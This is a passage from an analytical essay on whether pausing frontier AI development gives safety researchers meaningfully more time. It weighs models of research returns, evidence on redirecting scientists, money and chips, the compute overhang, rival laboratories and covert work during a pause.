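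Several commenters on the post doubted that the difference exists or that it matters much. One said that institutions such as peer review already let people divide up work that looks serial, and that new areas of mathematics had developed quickly as a result. Another suspected that the need to do work in sequence limited improvements in computer chips more than it limited safety research. The chip industry already had all the money it could use and safety research had very little, so growth might speed up safety research a lot and chip development only slightly.

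One commenter objected more generally that the argument needs many separate claims to hold at once. The commenter would give each claim a probability of no more than 50%, and all of them together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost any event can look improbable if people break one path to it into enough steps, ignore other paths, and assign low odds to steps that he considers 90% likely. The choice of odds matters a great deal, since seven independent claims have a joint probability of 0.8% if each is 50% likely and 48% if each is 90% likely.

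Other commenters thought economic growth was too indirect a cause. Research is a small part of the economy, so the reason for a slowdown may matter more than the slowdown itself. For example, a cold war between China and the United States would reduce growth but accelerate military research. Hard times could also make people less cooperative and more willing to take technological risks.

These last objections are weaker against a delay aimed at one technology, because such a delay need not make the world poorer. If only the hazardous field loses half its staff in the example above, the technology still takes 18.7 years, but the protective field works at full strength throughout, so its output rises by 87%. This gain occurs even if safety research is no more serial than hazardous research.

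It is also unclear how much of current safety research has to be done serially. Yudkowsky had in mind a theory that would take a long chain of insights to develop. Many current researchers experiment on existing AI models, which separate teams can do at the same time. Serial work matters most if those experiments turn out to be insufficient and safety depends on a theory.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

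Even if people knew exactly how much additional research would occur, they might not know whether it would be enough. In essays from about 2014, Cotton-Barratt considered research problems whose difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For simplicity, he assumed that researchers solve a problem once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, D, and get nothing before then. As a rough test, he counted the difficulty as deeply uncertain if no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 person-years, had more than a 30% chance of containing D.

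With so little information, he suggested treating D as equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then:

P(z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Success rises with the logarithm of effort, so every doubling of effort raises it by the same amount, whether from 100 person-years to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. He assumed the same diminishing returns when comparing risks that arrive soon with risks that arrive later.

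Suppose that a safety problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years, with each of the four orders of magnitude equally likely. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. A delay that adds 5% to total effort raises the chance of success by 0.5 points, one that adds 20% raises it by 2 points, and one that adds 57% raises it by 5 points. If the work required is measured as output after duplication, with λ at 0.5 as before, the three gains become 1.1, 2 and 3.3 points.

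A delay is more likely to allow a problem to be solved in time if people know that the problem is still unsolved. Suppose they have already spent 1,000 person-years on it without success. The total effort required must then lie between 1,000 and 100,000 person-years, a range of two orders of magnitude instead of four. Increasing the effort spent so far by 57% now has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. A government considering a delay shortly before the technology arrives would want this figure, since it already knows which problems remain open.

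All these numbers depend on a solution existing within the range. If there is a one-in-five chance that the problem is impossible, the original gains shrink by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt also discussed a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty. It gives an extra unit of effort an α/z chance of success, where α is a constant and z is the total effort so far, so the value of extra work is still inversely proportional to the work already done. But under this model, the problem is still certain to be solvable, and there is a real chance of a solution at any moment, even when researchers can see that they are far from one.

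The logarithmic rule fails when people know more about how much work a task needs. If a task includes 1,000 units of routine labour as well as an unknown part, the first 999 units cannot complete it. If a slow but reliable method takes 100,000 units, someone might find a shortcut sooner, but success is nearly certain once the total reaches 100,000. A delay that brings the total from 90,000 to 100,000 units would then be worth far more than the rule predicts.

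Fields usually contain many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argued that a field's total output should also rise roughly with the logarithm of effort. He assumed that the problems' difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If people solve the easiest problems first, they finish those that take about 100 hours each before moving on to a similar number that take about 1,000 hours each. The second group takes ten times as much work and yields about the same benefit.

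Researchers don't know the order of difficulty in advance, so Cotton-Barratt also tried an example in which they work on every problem at once. It has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The researchers have solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000, and 81 after 2,000. The final doubling solves 23 more problems, whereas a purely logarithmic rule fitted to the first two figures would predict about 18. The difference arises because the effort is divided among fewer problems as more are solved. He doubted that this would often happen in practice, because the number of open questions usually grows as a field develops.

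### When people must solve every problem

Logarithmic returns suggest that the first years of a delay are the most valuable, but later years can be more valuable if safety requires several solutions at once. Progress on one problem is worth little while the others are likely to remain unsolved. If there are four independent problems and each has a chance f of being solved in time, the chance of solving all four is f⁴. Raising f from 50% to 60% increases the overall chance from 6% to 13%, while raising it from 90% to 100% increases it from 66% to 100%.

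The writer Wei Dai uses this effect to argue that longer pauses in AI development may be worth more per year than short ones. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of failure starts at 50% and halves every ten years. For one problem, each decade adds half as much as the decade before. For four problems, the pattern is different:

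| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four | Gain from the last ten years, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 6% | – |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 25 points |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% | 27 points |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 19 points |

With four problems to solve, an extra year adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of success at the start, 2.9 points at year ten, and less after that. The gain peaks when the chance of failing on each problem has fallen to one in four. With ten problems, it peaks at one in ten, which takes about 23 years to reach. Returns therefore increase for longer when there are more problems, but the starting chance of success is much lower, at about 0.1% for ten.

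The effect depends on what counts as failure. If each solution removes a separate quarter of the danger, solving three of the four problems removes three quarters of it, and returns diminish just as they do for one problem. If any one of four safeguards would be enough, the chance of success in this example is already 94% without a pause, and ten more years raise it to 99.6%. The effect also depends on whether the problems are independent. If the same breakthrough would solve all four, they behave like a single problem.

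Wei Dai gives two further reasons why later years of a pause might be worth more. People with enhanced intelligence could begin to contribute as they grow up, and each new cohort could speed up the work. Humanity might also eventually understand the risks well enough to make a nearly optimal decision about AI, which could be to keep waiting, and the last bit of progress needed to reach that point would be extremely valuable. Both possibilities concern pauses of decades, so they add little to the value of a one- or two-year delay.

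### Both kinds of returns in one model

One model combines diminishing returns to yearly spending with a chance of success that can rise slowly and then fast. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. It calculates how quickly a donor should spend money to make the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks) go well. The stock of research, R, changes according to:

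dR/dt = x^η R^α − δR

Here x is yearly research spending. The exponent η plays the same role as λ, and α the same role as φ. The last term represents research that people forget or that stops being relevant, and δ is the share lost this way each year.

Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3 (90% range 0.1 to 0.6), so doubling the yearly budget increases new research by only 23%. They were unsure whether research becomes easier to divide up as a field develops or runs into a few bottlenecks that only a few people can resolve, so they set α at 0. They expected money to matter even less in a final period when everyone knows AGI is close, because few people would have the access and skills to do useful work. They set η at 0.05 for that period, so doubling the budget adds less than 4%. Delaying AGI in that period would help researchers much more than extra money would.

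They put δ, the rate at which older work loses value, at about 3% a year, which slightly reduces what a delay adds. If spending is constant and the stock starts at zero, extending a ten-year project to twelve years increases the final stock by 17%. Without this loss, the increase would be 20%.

The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve with preparedness, which combines research with influence over the companies that develop AI. In the medium-difficulty case, success has a 10% chance if AGI arrives immediately. Ten more units of preparedness raise that to 23%, and further steps of ten raise it to 45%, 69% and 86%. The same ten units add 13 percentage points at the bottom of the curve and 24 near the middle. A delay that moves the field into the steep part of the curve can therefore improve the chance of success much more than an equally long delay when the field is very unprepared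 or nearly ready.

With these assumptions, the model's recommended spending is usually 5% to 35% of available capital each year, compared with actual spending of at most 3%. The result depends on around 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose their values himself and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model's method also sometimes fails to find the best spending plan.

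Cook and Corlouer's model does not explicitly include research that other people would do without the donor's money, such as work in universities. They consider this the model's biggest weakness, especially if AGI is a long way off. Returns to spending are also constant over time in the model, although they could improve as funders learn to find and support good projects. AI progress and safety research do not affect each other in the equations, apart from rough adjustments a user can make.

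In the model, the donor's spending also does not affect when AGI arrives, so the model cannot be used to estimate the value of paying for a delay. A user could compare the results for an earlier and a later set of arrival dates, but would have to decide separately how much research other people would do in the extra years.

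## Whether halted researchers, money and equipment move to protective work

A pause frees the people, money and equipment that would have gone into hazardous research. If much of this goes into protective research, the pause adds far more than a few extra years of work by the existing safety staff.

A field of 100 safety researchers would do 1,000 person-years of work in ten years. A two-year pause adds 200 person-years if nobody joins them. Suppose the pause also halts the work of 400 researchers on the risky technology. If a tenth of them switch to protective work for those two years and are half as productive as the existing safety researchers, they contribute the equivalent of 40 person-years, and the pause adds 240 in total. If half of them switch and are fully productive, the pause adds 600.

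When the hazardous field is much bigger than the protective one, moving even a small share of its resources can greatly expand protective work. The search of four leading AI companies described earlier found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. If 4% of the other employees moved to safety, the number of safety staff would more than double, although many of those other employees are not researchers.

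The elasticity of substitution is economists' measure of how readily people replace one thing with another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two changes when their relative price or reward changes by 1%. Suppose that pay in protective work rises by 10% relative to pay in hazardous work. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio of protective to hazardous researchers rises by about 20%, and some 15 of the 400 switch. With an elasticity of 0.2, it rises by 2%, and only one or two do. (When a single resource has two possible uses, as here, economists often call the measure the elasticity of transformation.)

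A pause changes incentives much more than a 10% difference in pay does. It removes the reward for hazardous research, so nearly everyone who was doing it has to do something else. They can move to protective work, but they can also move to a third field, wait for the pause to end, or leave research altogether. The owners of money and equipment have similar choices. The share of researchers, money and equipment that moves to protective work depends on how attractive that work is compared with the alternatives.

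### People

Some of the best evidence on how readily scientists change direction comes from American medical research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied competitions run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists often propose their own topics to the NIH, but in these competitions the agency sets aside money for a narrow topic it chooses, such as therapies for opioid abuse. Myers recorded which scientists applied and measured how similar each topic was to their earlier publications, using an algorithm that scores two texts as similar when both often use the same rare terms. If scientists apply for a topic unlike their earlier work only when the grant is large, their choices show how much money it takes to get them to change topics.

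Getting scientists to change direction took a lot of money. According to Myers's summary of the research, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, while a typical competition had $2–3 million available. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reports, from an earlier version of the paper, that a change of one standard deviation required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

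A standard deviation is a small change in research topic. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives examples of what a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might work on next: a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method of tracking genetic changes in viruses. Each is about one standard deviation from its neighbour. Money also influenced who applied much less than familiarity did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

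If it costs $4 million to persuade one scientist to make a 30% change, the philanthropic money that went to AI safety in 2024 would be enough to persuade about 30. The comparison is rough because the $4 million also pays for the research itself, and medical laboratories are expensive, with single pieces of equipment often costing more than $100,000.

Moving scientists to new topics could cost less during a pause. The scientists Myers studied could carry on with their existing work, so part of the $4 million presumably compensates them for giving up a promising project. Scientists whose projects have already stopped need no such compensation, though they still have to learn a new subject. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these competitions to fill gaps left by ordinary applications, so the topics may be less popular than average and moving scientists to them may cost more.

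Halted researchers will probably look first for the permitted topic closest to their old work, which may not be a protective one. An engineer who can no longer train larger language models might work on making existing models cheaper to run. Some protective work is close enough to attract them, since testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes many of the same skills as building it. Other protective work, such as designing a treaty, uses few of those skills.

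Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of NIH budget limits unrelated to the proposals. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the agency's chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years. Effects of that length would outlast a pause of a year or two, but in a ten-year pause funders would probably have to keep paying for researchers to stay in protective work.

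The length of the pause also affects how many researchers wait for it to end. Few would retrain for protective work during a six-month pause if their employers kept paying them. A pause with no end date gives them more reason to retrain, but also more reason to take a job in another industry or move somewhere the rules do not apply.

People who do switch may be especially useful. Myers found that scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost of attracting them.

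### Money

Money can be redirected without the retraining that researchers may need, but whether it moves to protective work depends on the funder's goals. Investors who finance hazardous research usually expect a profit, so when the research stops, they may choose to fund another product rather than a safety programme that earns nothing. A government agency can more easily shift its next round of grants to protective work.

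Energy companies offer a useful comparison because many of them work on both clean and polluting technologies. *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, working paper 2009, journal article 2012) examined whether new energy research takes resources from other research. In American industries that did little energy research, total research spending did not fall when energy research rose elsewhere in the economy. For industries that did a lot of energy research, the data were too imprecise to show whether new projects replaced old ones.

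Popp and Newell then examined individual firms, using patents from 1970 to 1999 as a stand-in for research spending. Among 31 firms working on alternative energy, each additional alternative-energy patent came with about one fewer patent on something else, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the calculation. The variables they used to separate cause from effect were also too weak to be reliable, though the result held after one attempt to correct for this. They found no significant effect among 13 firms with automotive patents, but had much less data on them.

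The displaced research seems to have been mostly on polluting technologies. In his own summary, also called *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp reports that at 12 oil-refining companies, alternative-energy patents tended to replace patents on refining and drilling. This is encouraging for a pause because it suggests that a firm with both kinds of research and a limited budget will do less of one when it does more of the other.

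But the oil companies had a commercial reason to switch. Alternative-energy patents peaked during the energy crises of the 1970s and then declined. Popp attributes these changes to firms following profits as the relative value of clean and dirty research changed. A pause does not by itself make protective research profitable, even though it makes hazardous research less valuable.

Regulation can supply that incentive. Popp and Newell cite a survey of Austrian firms after the government introduced new standards for volatile organic compounds, a group of air pollutants. Most of the firms cancelled or postponed other research to do more environmental research, presumably because they needed the results to comply. A pause would give developers a similar reason to pay for protective work if it ended only when they could demonstrate certain safety properties, but not if it ended on a fixed date.

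Even when money moves, higher wages may absorb some of it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data and found that a significant fraction of any increase in government research spending raises scientists' wages, because most of the spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists responds little to pay. He calculated that conventional estimates of how effective this spending is might be 30–50% too high. If a safety budget grows by 20% but wages rise by 10%, the staff grows by only 9%. Firms that receive no government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research.

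A pause should reduce this problem because it frees people at the same time as money. If 400 researchers from hazardous projects need new work, safety organisations can hire some of them without bidding up pay. Wages could still rise for people the pause does not free, such as the experienced safety researchers who supervise newcomers. Popp concludes from Goolsbee's findings that gradual, consistent funding increases encourage people to train as researchers, and so work better than sudden surges.

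Later evidence on public research funding is more favourable. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) identified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five large US agencies. They found that increases in non-defence research funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. This is compatible with Goolsbee's results, because the wage increases he found were largest in defence-related occupations, such as physicist and aeronautical engineer.

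Researchers agree less about whether public money drives out private money. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) cites a study in which each additional dollar of public research led to 27 cents more private research. Popp and Newell found a small effect in the opposite direction in industries that did a lot of energy research. Neither result comes from a case in which a government stopped one kind of research and paid for another.

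How funders divide the money could matter as much as the total. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham compared how budgets and other resources are divided among scientists with the division that would produce the most research. They estimate that dividing current funds better would increase research as much as raising total budgets by about 40%. But it is hard to predict how much more or less each scientist should have, so funders who hurriedly redistribute a halted field's budget may achieve little of this gain.

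### Equipment

Computer chips are probably the easiest of the three inputs to switch. An AI developer can use the same chips to train a stronger model, test an existing one for dangerous behaviour, or answer customers' questions. This would change under the worldwide halt described earlier, because factories would make only chips that are impractical for training.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how a developer divides its computing power among these uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets out the model, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies it to competing companies. Both are single-author preprints. Their numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate a scenario and are not estimates.

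The model covers the period from an AI system that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without restrictions, this takes 18 months. During that time the developer uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for research that makes its models more capable, and 5% for safety research. The stock of safety knowledge, S, grows according to:

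dS/dt = σ(F) y(s)

F is how capable the most advanced model is. The yield σ(F) is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the usual 5% share. The learning multiplier y(s) is how much faster or slower safety knowledge grows when the share of computing power in safety research is s:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 √(s/0.05)

The first term, 0.5, represents learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what the developer learns from studying models already in use. The second term represents learning that does need dedicated computing power, with diminishing returns. The two terms add up to 1 at the usual share.

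If a pause moves all the computing power from capability research to safety, the safety share rises from 5% to 55%, an elevenfold increase. Half of ordinary learning does not use dedicated computing power, so it does not speed up. The other half grows with the square root of computing power, so it becomes about 3.3 times as fast. Overall, safety researchers learn about 2.2 times as fast.

| Use of computing power during a 12-month pause | Safety share | Learning multiplier | Equivalent months of ordinary learning |
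|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0% | 0.50 | 6 |
| Capability share goes to customers, safety share unchanged | 5% | 1.00 | 12 |
| Capability share goes to safety | 55% | 2.16 | 26 |
| All of it goes to safety | 100% | 2.74 | 33 |

A pause can contain more than four times as much safety learning if the spare computing power goes to safety research instead of customers. In one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a temporary pause, customers get all the spare computing power. Gan adds a version in which the share used for capability research goes to safety research, based on Amodei's case for using the extra time to improve safety. Developers who are free to choose might prefer to serve customers because customers pay them.

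The customers-only version is also simpler to enforce, because inspectors would only need to check that nobody was using the chips to train or improve models. In the other version, they would have to check that work labelled as safety research really was safety research.

The 2.2 figure depends heavily on the formula's assumptions. The multiplier would be 3.3 if all safety learning needed dedicated computing power, and 1.2 if only a tenth of it did. With the original half-and-half split but no diminishing returns, it would be 6. Doubling the usual safety share speeds up learning by 21% in Gan's model, close to the 23% that Cook and Corlouer's model gives for doubling a yearly research budget. The similarity is weak support for either number, since both are based on judgment.

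Gan's model has no separate variable for researchers. A safety team that suddenly received eleven times as many chips might have too few people to design experiments for them, which would lower the multiplier unless halted researchers joined the team. The formula also depends on the share of computing power, not the amount. Total computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a 5% share contains four times as much after a year but produces no faster learning. If growing computing power does help safety researchers, the last two rows of the table understate what they could learn.

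### Whether stopping one kind of research starves the other

In the case for moving resources, protective and hazardous research compete for the same inputs. An opposing argument is that they are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive. On this view, the elasticity of substitution between them in producing safety is low. If it were zero, safety would require both in fixed proportions, and stopping hazardous research would also stop protective research, however many people and chips moved to it.

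Safety researchers may learn less during a pause in AI development, because they study the models that capability researchers build. Newer models also help them do their research. According to Gan, Amodei thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with those of a few years earlier. In the equation for safety knowledge, the yield σ(F) could rise with capability, in which case a pause would hold it at its current level. Gan's main scenario keeps the yield constant, so it leaves out this disadvantage of a pause.

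Suppose instead that the yield would double over the coming year if development continued. Safety researchers with their usual share of computing power would then learn about as much in that year as they would in 17 months at today's yield. In a year-long pause, they would do 12 months of learning at today's yield with the same share, or 26 if the capability share also moved to safety.

Even the pause with 12 months of learning increases how much researchers have learned by the time the dangerous technology arrives. The better models come a year later, but safety researchers can still use each of them in turn once development resumes.

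Researchers can also keep studying existing models during a pause, so the loss of safety research depends on how quickly they run out of things to learn from those models. Suppose that 100 safety researchers produce 100 units of work in the first year of a pause, and that their output falls by 20% every year because they have nothing new to study. Over a two-year pause, they produce 180 units, compared with 200 if their output had stayed constant. Over a ten-year pause, they produce about 446 instead of 1,000, with only 13 in the last year. Safety research's dependence on new models is therefore a minor objection to a short pause but a serious one to a long pause.

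The reply is weaker if a rule stops shared work or denies safety researchers access to the most capable existing models. Safety researchers then also lose part of the stock, and moving more people into the field may not make up for that loss.

Experiments could show which view is closer to the truth. Researchers could keep studying one older model for several years and record whether they still find anything useful. They could give randomly selected safety teams early access to a stronger model and compare their work with that of teams using the previous model. They could also test how often safety methods developed on a weaker model still work on a stronger one. Gan assumes in the main scenario that knowledge carries over fully. If it usually doesn't, much of the work done during a pause would lose its value once development resumed.

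Trends in the two kinds of research are much less informative, because both can grow with the total budget even if they compete for shares of it. In Popp and Newell's data on the 12 oil refiners, the number of patents each year tended to rise and fall together for every pair of the seven areas of technology. As shares of the year's patents, alternative energy and refining moved strongly in opposite directions, but shares add up to 100%, so a rise in one always means a fall somewhere else. A better test would be a case in which hazardous research stopped while the budget for protective research stayed the same. Past moratoria and company pauses come closest to this.

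## How much hazardous research continues during a delay

Moving researchers to protective work achieves less if hazardous research continues elsewhere during a pause, or if developers quickly make up the lost time after it. The net delay, which is the extra time protective researchers get, is then shorter than the pause.

A dangerous technology arrives once people have done enough hazardous research. A 12-month pause therefore delays it by 12 months only if nobody does that research during the pause and research then resumes at its previous speed. Rivals, secret projects and exempted work add research during the pause. Progress in shared inputs, such as computer chips, makes research faster afterwards, so the net delay can be less than half the pause even if everybody complies.

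### A pause that everyone observes

In Gan's model of an AI developer, which is an illustration and not a forecast, growing inputs shorten a delay. Computing power quadruples every year. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for research, so it doubles in a year if the developer keeps using the same share. Better AI models also speed up research, but the speedup depends on their capabilities and not on the date, so it doesn't affect the comparisons below. At normal effort, with half its computing power devoted to capability research, the developer takes 18 months to reach the final system, which outperforms top human experts.

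One unit is the amount of research a developer working normally does in the first 12 months. By month t, that developer has done 2^(t/12) − 1 units, so the full 18 months comes to 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83 units. Under any other policy, the final system arrives in the month T when total research reaches 1.83 units.

If the developer halves the share of computing power it uses for research, it works at 1/√2, or about 71%, of its normal speed:

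(2^(T/12) − 1)/√2 = 1.83, so T ≈ 22.1 months

Halving the effort delays the final system by only about four months, as Gan also calculates. Now suppose the developer stops capability research completely for 12 months at the start and then returns to normal effort. It misses the first unit and has to do all 1.83 units afterwards:

2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83, so T ≈ 23.2 months

The net delay is about 5 months. When the pause ends, the developer has four times as much computing power as it had at the start, so it works twice as fast and finishes in 11.2 months what would have taken 18.

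Earlier milestones are delayed more than the final one because the developer has had less time to catch up. A capability level that would have arrived in month t now arrives in month 12 × log₂(2^(t/12) + 1). The last two columns of the table combine these dates with the learning rates given earlier for a pause, which are 0.5 times the usual speed if all the computing power is used to serve customers and about 2.2 times if the capability share goes to safety.

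| Arrival without the pause | Arrival with the pause | Net delay, in months | Extra months of safety learning, all chips serve customers | Extra months of safety learning, research chips go to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after month 0 | Month 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 25.9 |
| Month 6 | Month 15.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 23.2 |
| Month 12 | Month 19.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 20.9 |
| Month 15 | Month 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 20.0 |
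| Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 | −0.8 | 19.1 |

If all the chips serve customers, safety researchers know slightly less when the final system arrives than they would have without a pause, because they lose six months of learning during the pause and regain only five. They would know more if they learned at 57% of their usual speed during the pause instead of 50%. Even with perfect compliance, a pause can therefore add almost no protective research by the most dangerous stage. If the research chips go to safety instead, the same pause adds more than a year and a half of learning at the usual speed.

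Longer pauses delay the final system by a larger share of their length. A 6-month pause delays it by 2.4 months (40%), a 24-month pause by 12.5 months (52%), and a 36-month pause by 21.6 months (60%). After the 36-month pause, the developer needs 3.6 months to complete the path that would have taken 18 months without a pause.

The amount of work remaining when the pause begins has an even larger effect. A 12-month pause that begins in month 12 of the 18-month path postpones the final system by 9.3 months, because little work remains in which to catch up. If the path takes five years at normal effort, a 12-month pause at the start postpones the end by only about half a month. This assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months for five years, which would multiply it about a thousandfold. When inputs grow that fast, an early pause mainly affects the technologies that would have come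 soon after it.

### Choosing not to catch up

A developer that starts a year late can use its extra computing power to do the same research with a smaller share of its chips, rather than to make up for lost time. It can follow its original path exactly, with each milestone 12 months late, by using one eighth of its computing power for research instead of one half. If it has K chips when the pause begins, it has the equivalent of 4K a year later, and one eighth of 4K is half of K. The same is true in every later month. Gan calls this the replay identity. After a two-year wait, the developer would need only one thirty-second.

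The net delay therefore depends partly on what developers choose to do after the pause. A 12-month pause delays the technology by 5 months if they return to using their usual share of computing power for hazardous research, and by 12 months if they limit that share to an eighth. The limit would also free computing power for safety research. If customers keep their usual 45%, safety research can have 42.5% instead of 5%, and by Gan's formula safety researchers would learn about twice as fast throughout the 18 months of renewed development.

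A developer has little commercial reason to make this choice alone, because a competitor that uses half of its computing power for research will overtake it. A government that wants the full 12 months would have to limit research after the pause as well as during it. For another 18 months, it would need inspectors who can tell capability research from other uses of chips, at a time when companies can gain a lot by hiding some of that research.

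### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of inputs that accumulates during a pause and speeds up progress after it. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an international agreement could make development very fast once the agreement ends. In the 12-month example, the second half of the capability range takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9, so people have less time to react to the most capable systems.

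A stronger version of the argument is that a pause gains nothing, because slower progress now means correspondingly faster progress later. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists a form of this among the objections she has heard. She also complains that people treat any restraint that cannot last forever as gaining no time, when real-world effects are usually finite. Gan's equations support her. Catching up reduces the delay but never eliminates it, since the developer still has to do the research it missed. The remaining delay can be trivial, though, as in the five-year example.

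The effect also depends on how much the inputs grow during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. In the next table, that rate can vary during the 12-month pause but returns to the usual rate afterwards.

| Growth in computing power during a 12-month pause | Months needed to finish after the pause | Net delay, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 12.0 |
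| Doubles | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Quadruples, as in Gan's model | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Grows eightfold | 8.6 | 2.6 |

One reply to the overhang argument is that computing power would grow more slowly during a pause. Companies buy chips partly to train stronger models, so a ban on training should reduce demand and discourage investment in new factories. But they also buy chips to serve customers, and a pause that leaves all computing power for customers gives them a reason to keep building. Gan notes that a developer limited to a fixed share of its computing power could even invest more to restore its speed. Demand would probably fall most under a long pause, since companies that expect training to resume within a year may want the chips ready.

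Another reply is that a pause can cover the inputs too. Grace lists restrictions on making and selling computing hardware among the ways to slow AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible regime that combines limits on the computing power used in training with hardware consolidation, restrictions on research and international verification. The worldwide halt described earlier would also cover chip factories. If such rules held computing power constant, a 12-month pause would yield the full 12 months.

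Methods are harder to freeze than chips. If researchers double what they get from each chip while computing power quadruples, the effect is the same as an eightfold growth in computing power, and the net delay falls to 2.6 months. Rules against such research could prevent this, but they would also stop some shared work.

Even a large overhang does not always make a pause harmful. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if safety research produces nothing, because the developer passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed at each. The benefit disappears if the pause begins after about month 13, when the system in use during the wait is already dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. People who worry about an overhang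 usually expect rapid advances to be more dangerous, and if they are right, the catch-up could add more risk than it removes.

### Rivals outside the agreement

If only some developers stop, the others can keep going, just as biologists may move restricted work to a country that allows it. Gan considers three equally advanced AI laboratories competing for a commercial prize. At the usual research share, all of them finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan holds one laboratory to a lower research share, lets the others respond, and compares the result with holding all three to that share.

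The rivals slow down a little when one laboratory drops back. The arrival dates in the table follow from the rivals' new research shares and the equation above.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | First arrival if one laboratory holds back | Arrival if all three do | Risk reduction from one laboratory, as a share of the common rule's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | Month 18.5 | Month 28.2 | 30% |
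| 5% | 44% | Month 18.7 | Month 33.1 | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | Month 20.1 | Month 69 | 27% |

When one of the three laboratories almost stops its research, the technology first arrives about two months later, compared with more than four years later when a common rule holds all three to that level. The single laboratory still achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk, mostly because its own systems cause less danger. Gan assumes that each laboratory contributes a third of the total danger when all three develop at the same pace. If the first laboratory to finish would instead cause most of the danger, the two-month delay better indicates what one laboratory can achieve alone.

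A leader whose rivals depend on its work can delay the technology by much more. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower does some research of its own and also copies methods and models from the leader. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs longer than six months to catch up. If both speeds are otherwise steady, the catch-up time is

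Catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

where u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own when the leader halts. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the six-month lead gives the leader about 12 months. If copying supplies only a third, u is 0.5 and the leader has 7.3 months.

Gan infers that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, using the AI Futures Project's figures for the size of the leader's lead and the follower's catch-up time (about 12 months). Nobody has measured that share directly. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

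On the original assumptions, a leader that pauses alone for 36 months loses its lead after 12 months, so the follower makes the next improvement beyond the leader's halted model only a year late. But the follower does research at only about 13% of the leader's pace for the same capability and date, so the leader overtakes it after resuming in month 36 and still completes the final system first, in month 39.6. In this case, rivals shorten the delay for early milestones but not for the final system.

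In the same model, a leader can also slow down without ever losing its place by using about 0.9% of its computing power for research. It would then take nearly 47 months to finish instead of 18. This is much more encouraging than the result for three equal laboratories, and the difference comes from how far behind the rivals are and how much they copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses the same effect to argue that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable methods to steal.

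### Covert work

Some parties to an agreement may continue research in secret. In Gan's model, research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so even a small hidden project makes considerable progress. A developer that secretly uses 1% of its normal research computing works at 10% of its normal speed, and one that uses 10% works at 32%. If the developer builds on those results after a 12-month pause, the net delay falls from 5.2 months to 4.8 in the 1% case and 3.7 in the 10% case. The square root may overstate what very small projects can do, since training an advanced model may require many chips in one place, which is also hard to hide.

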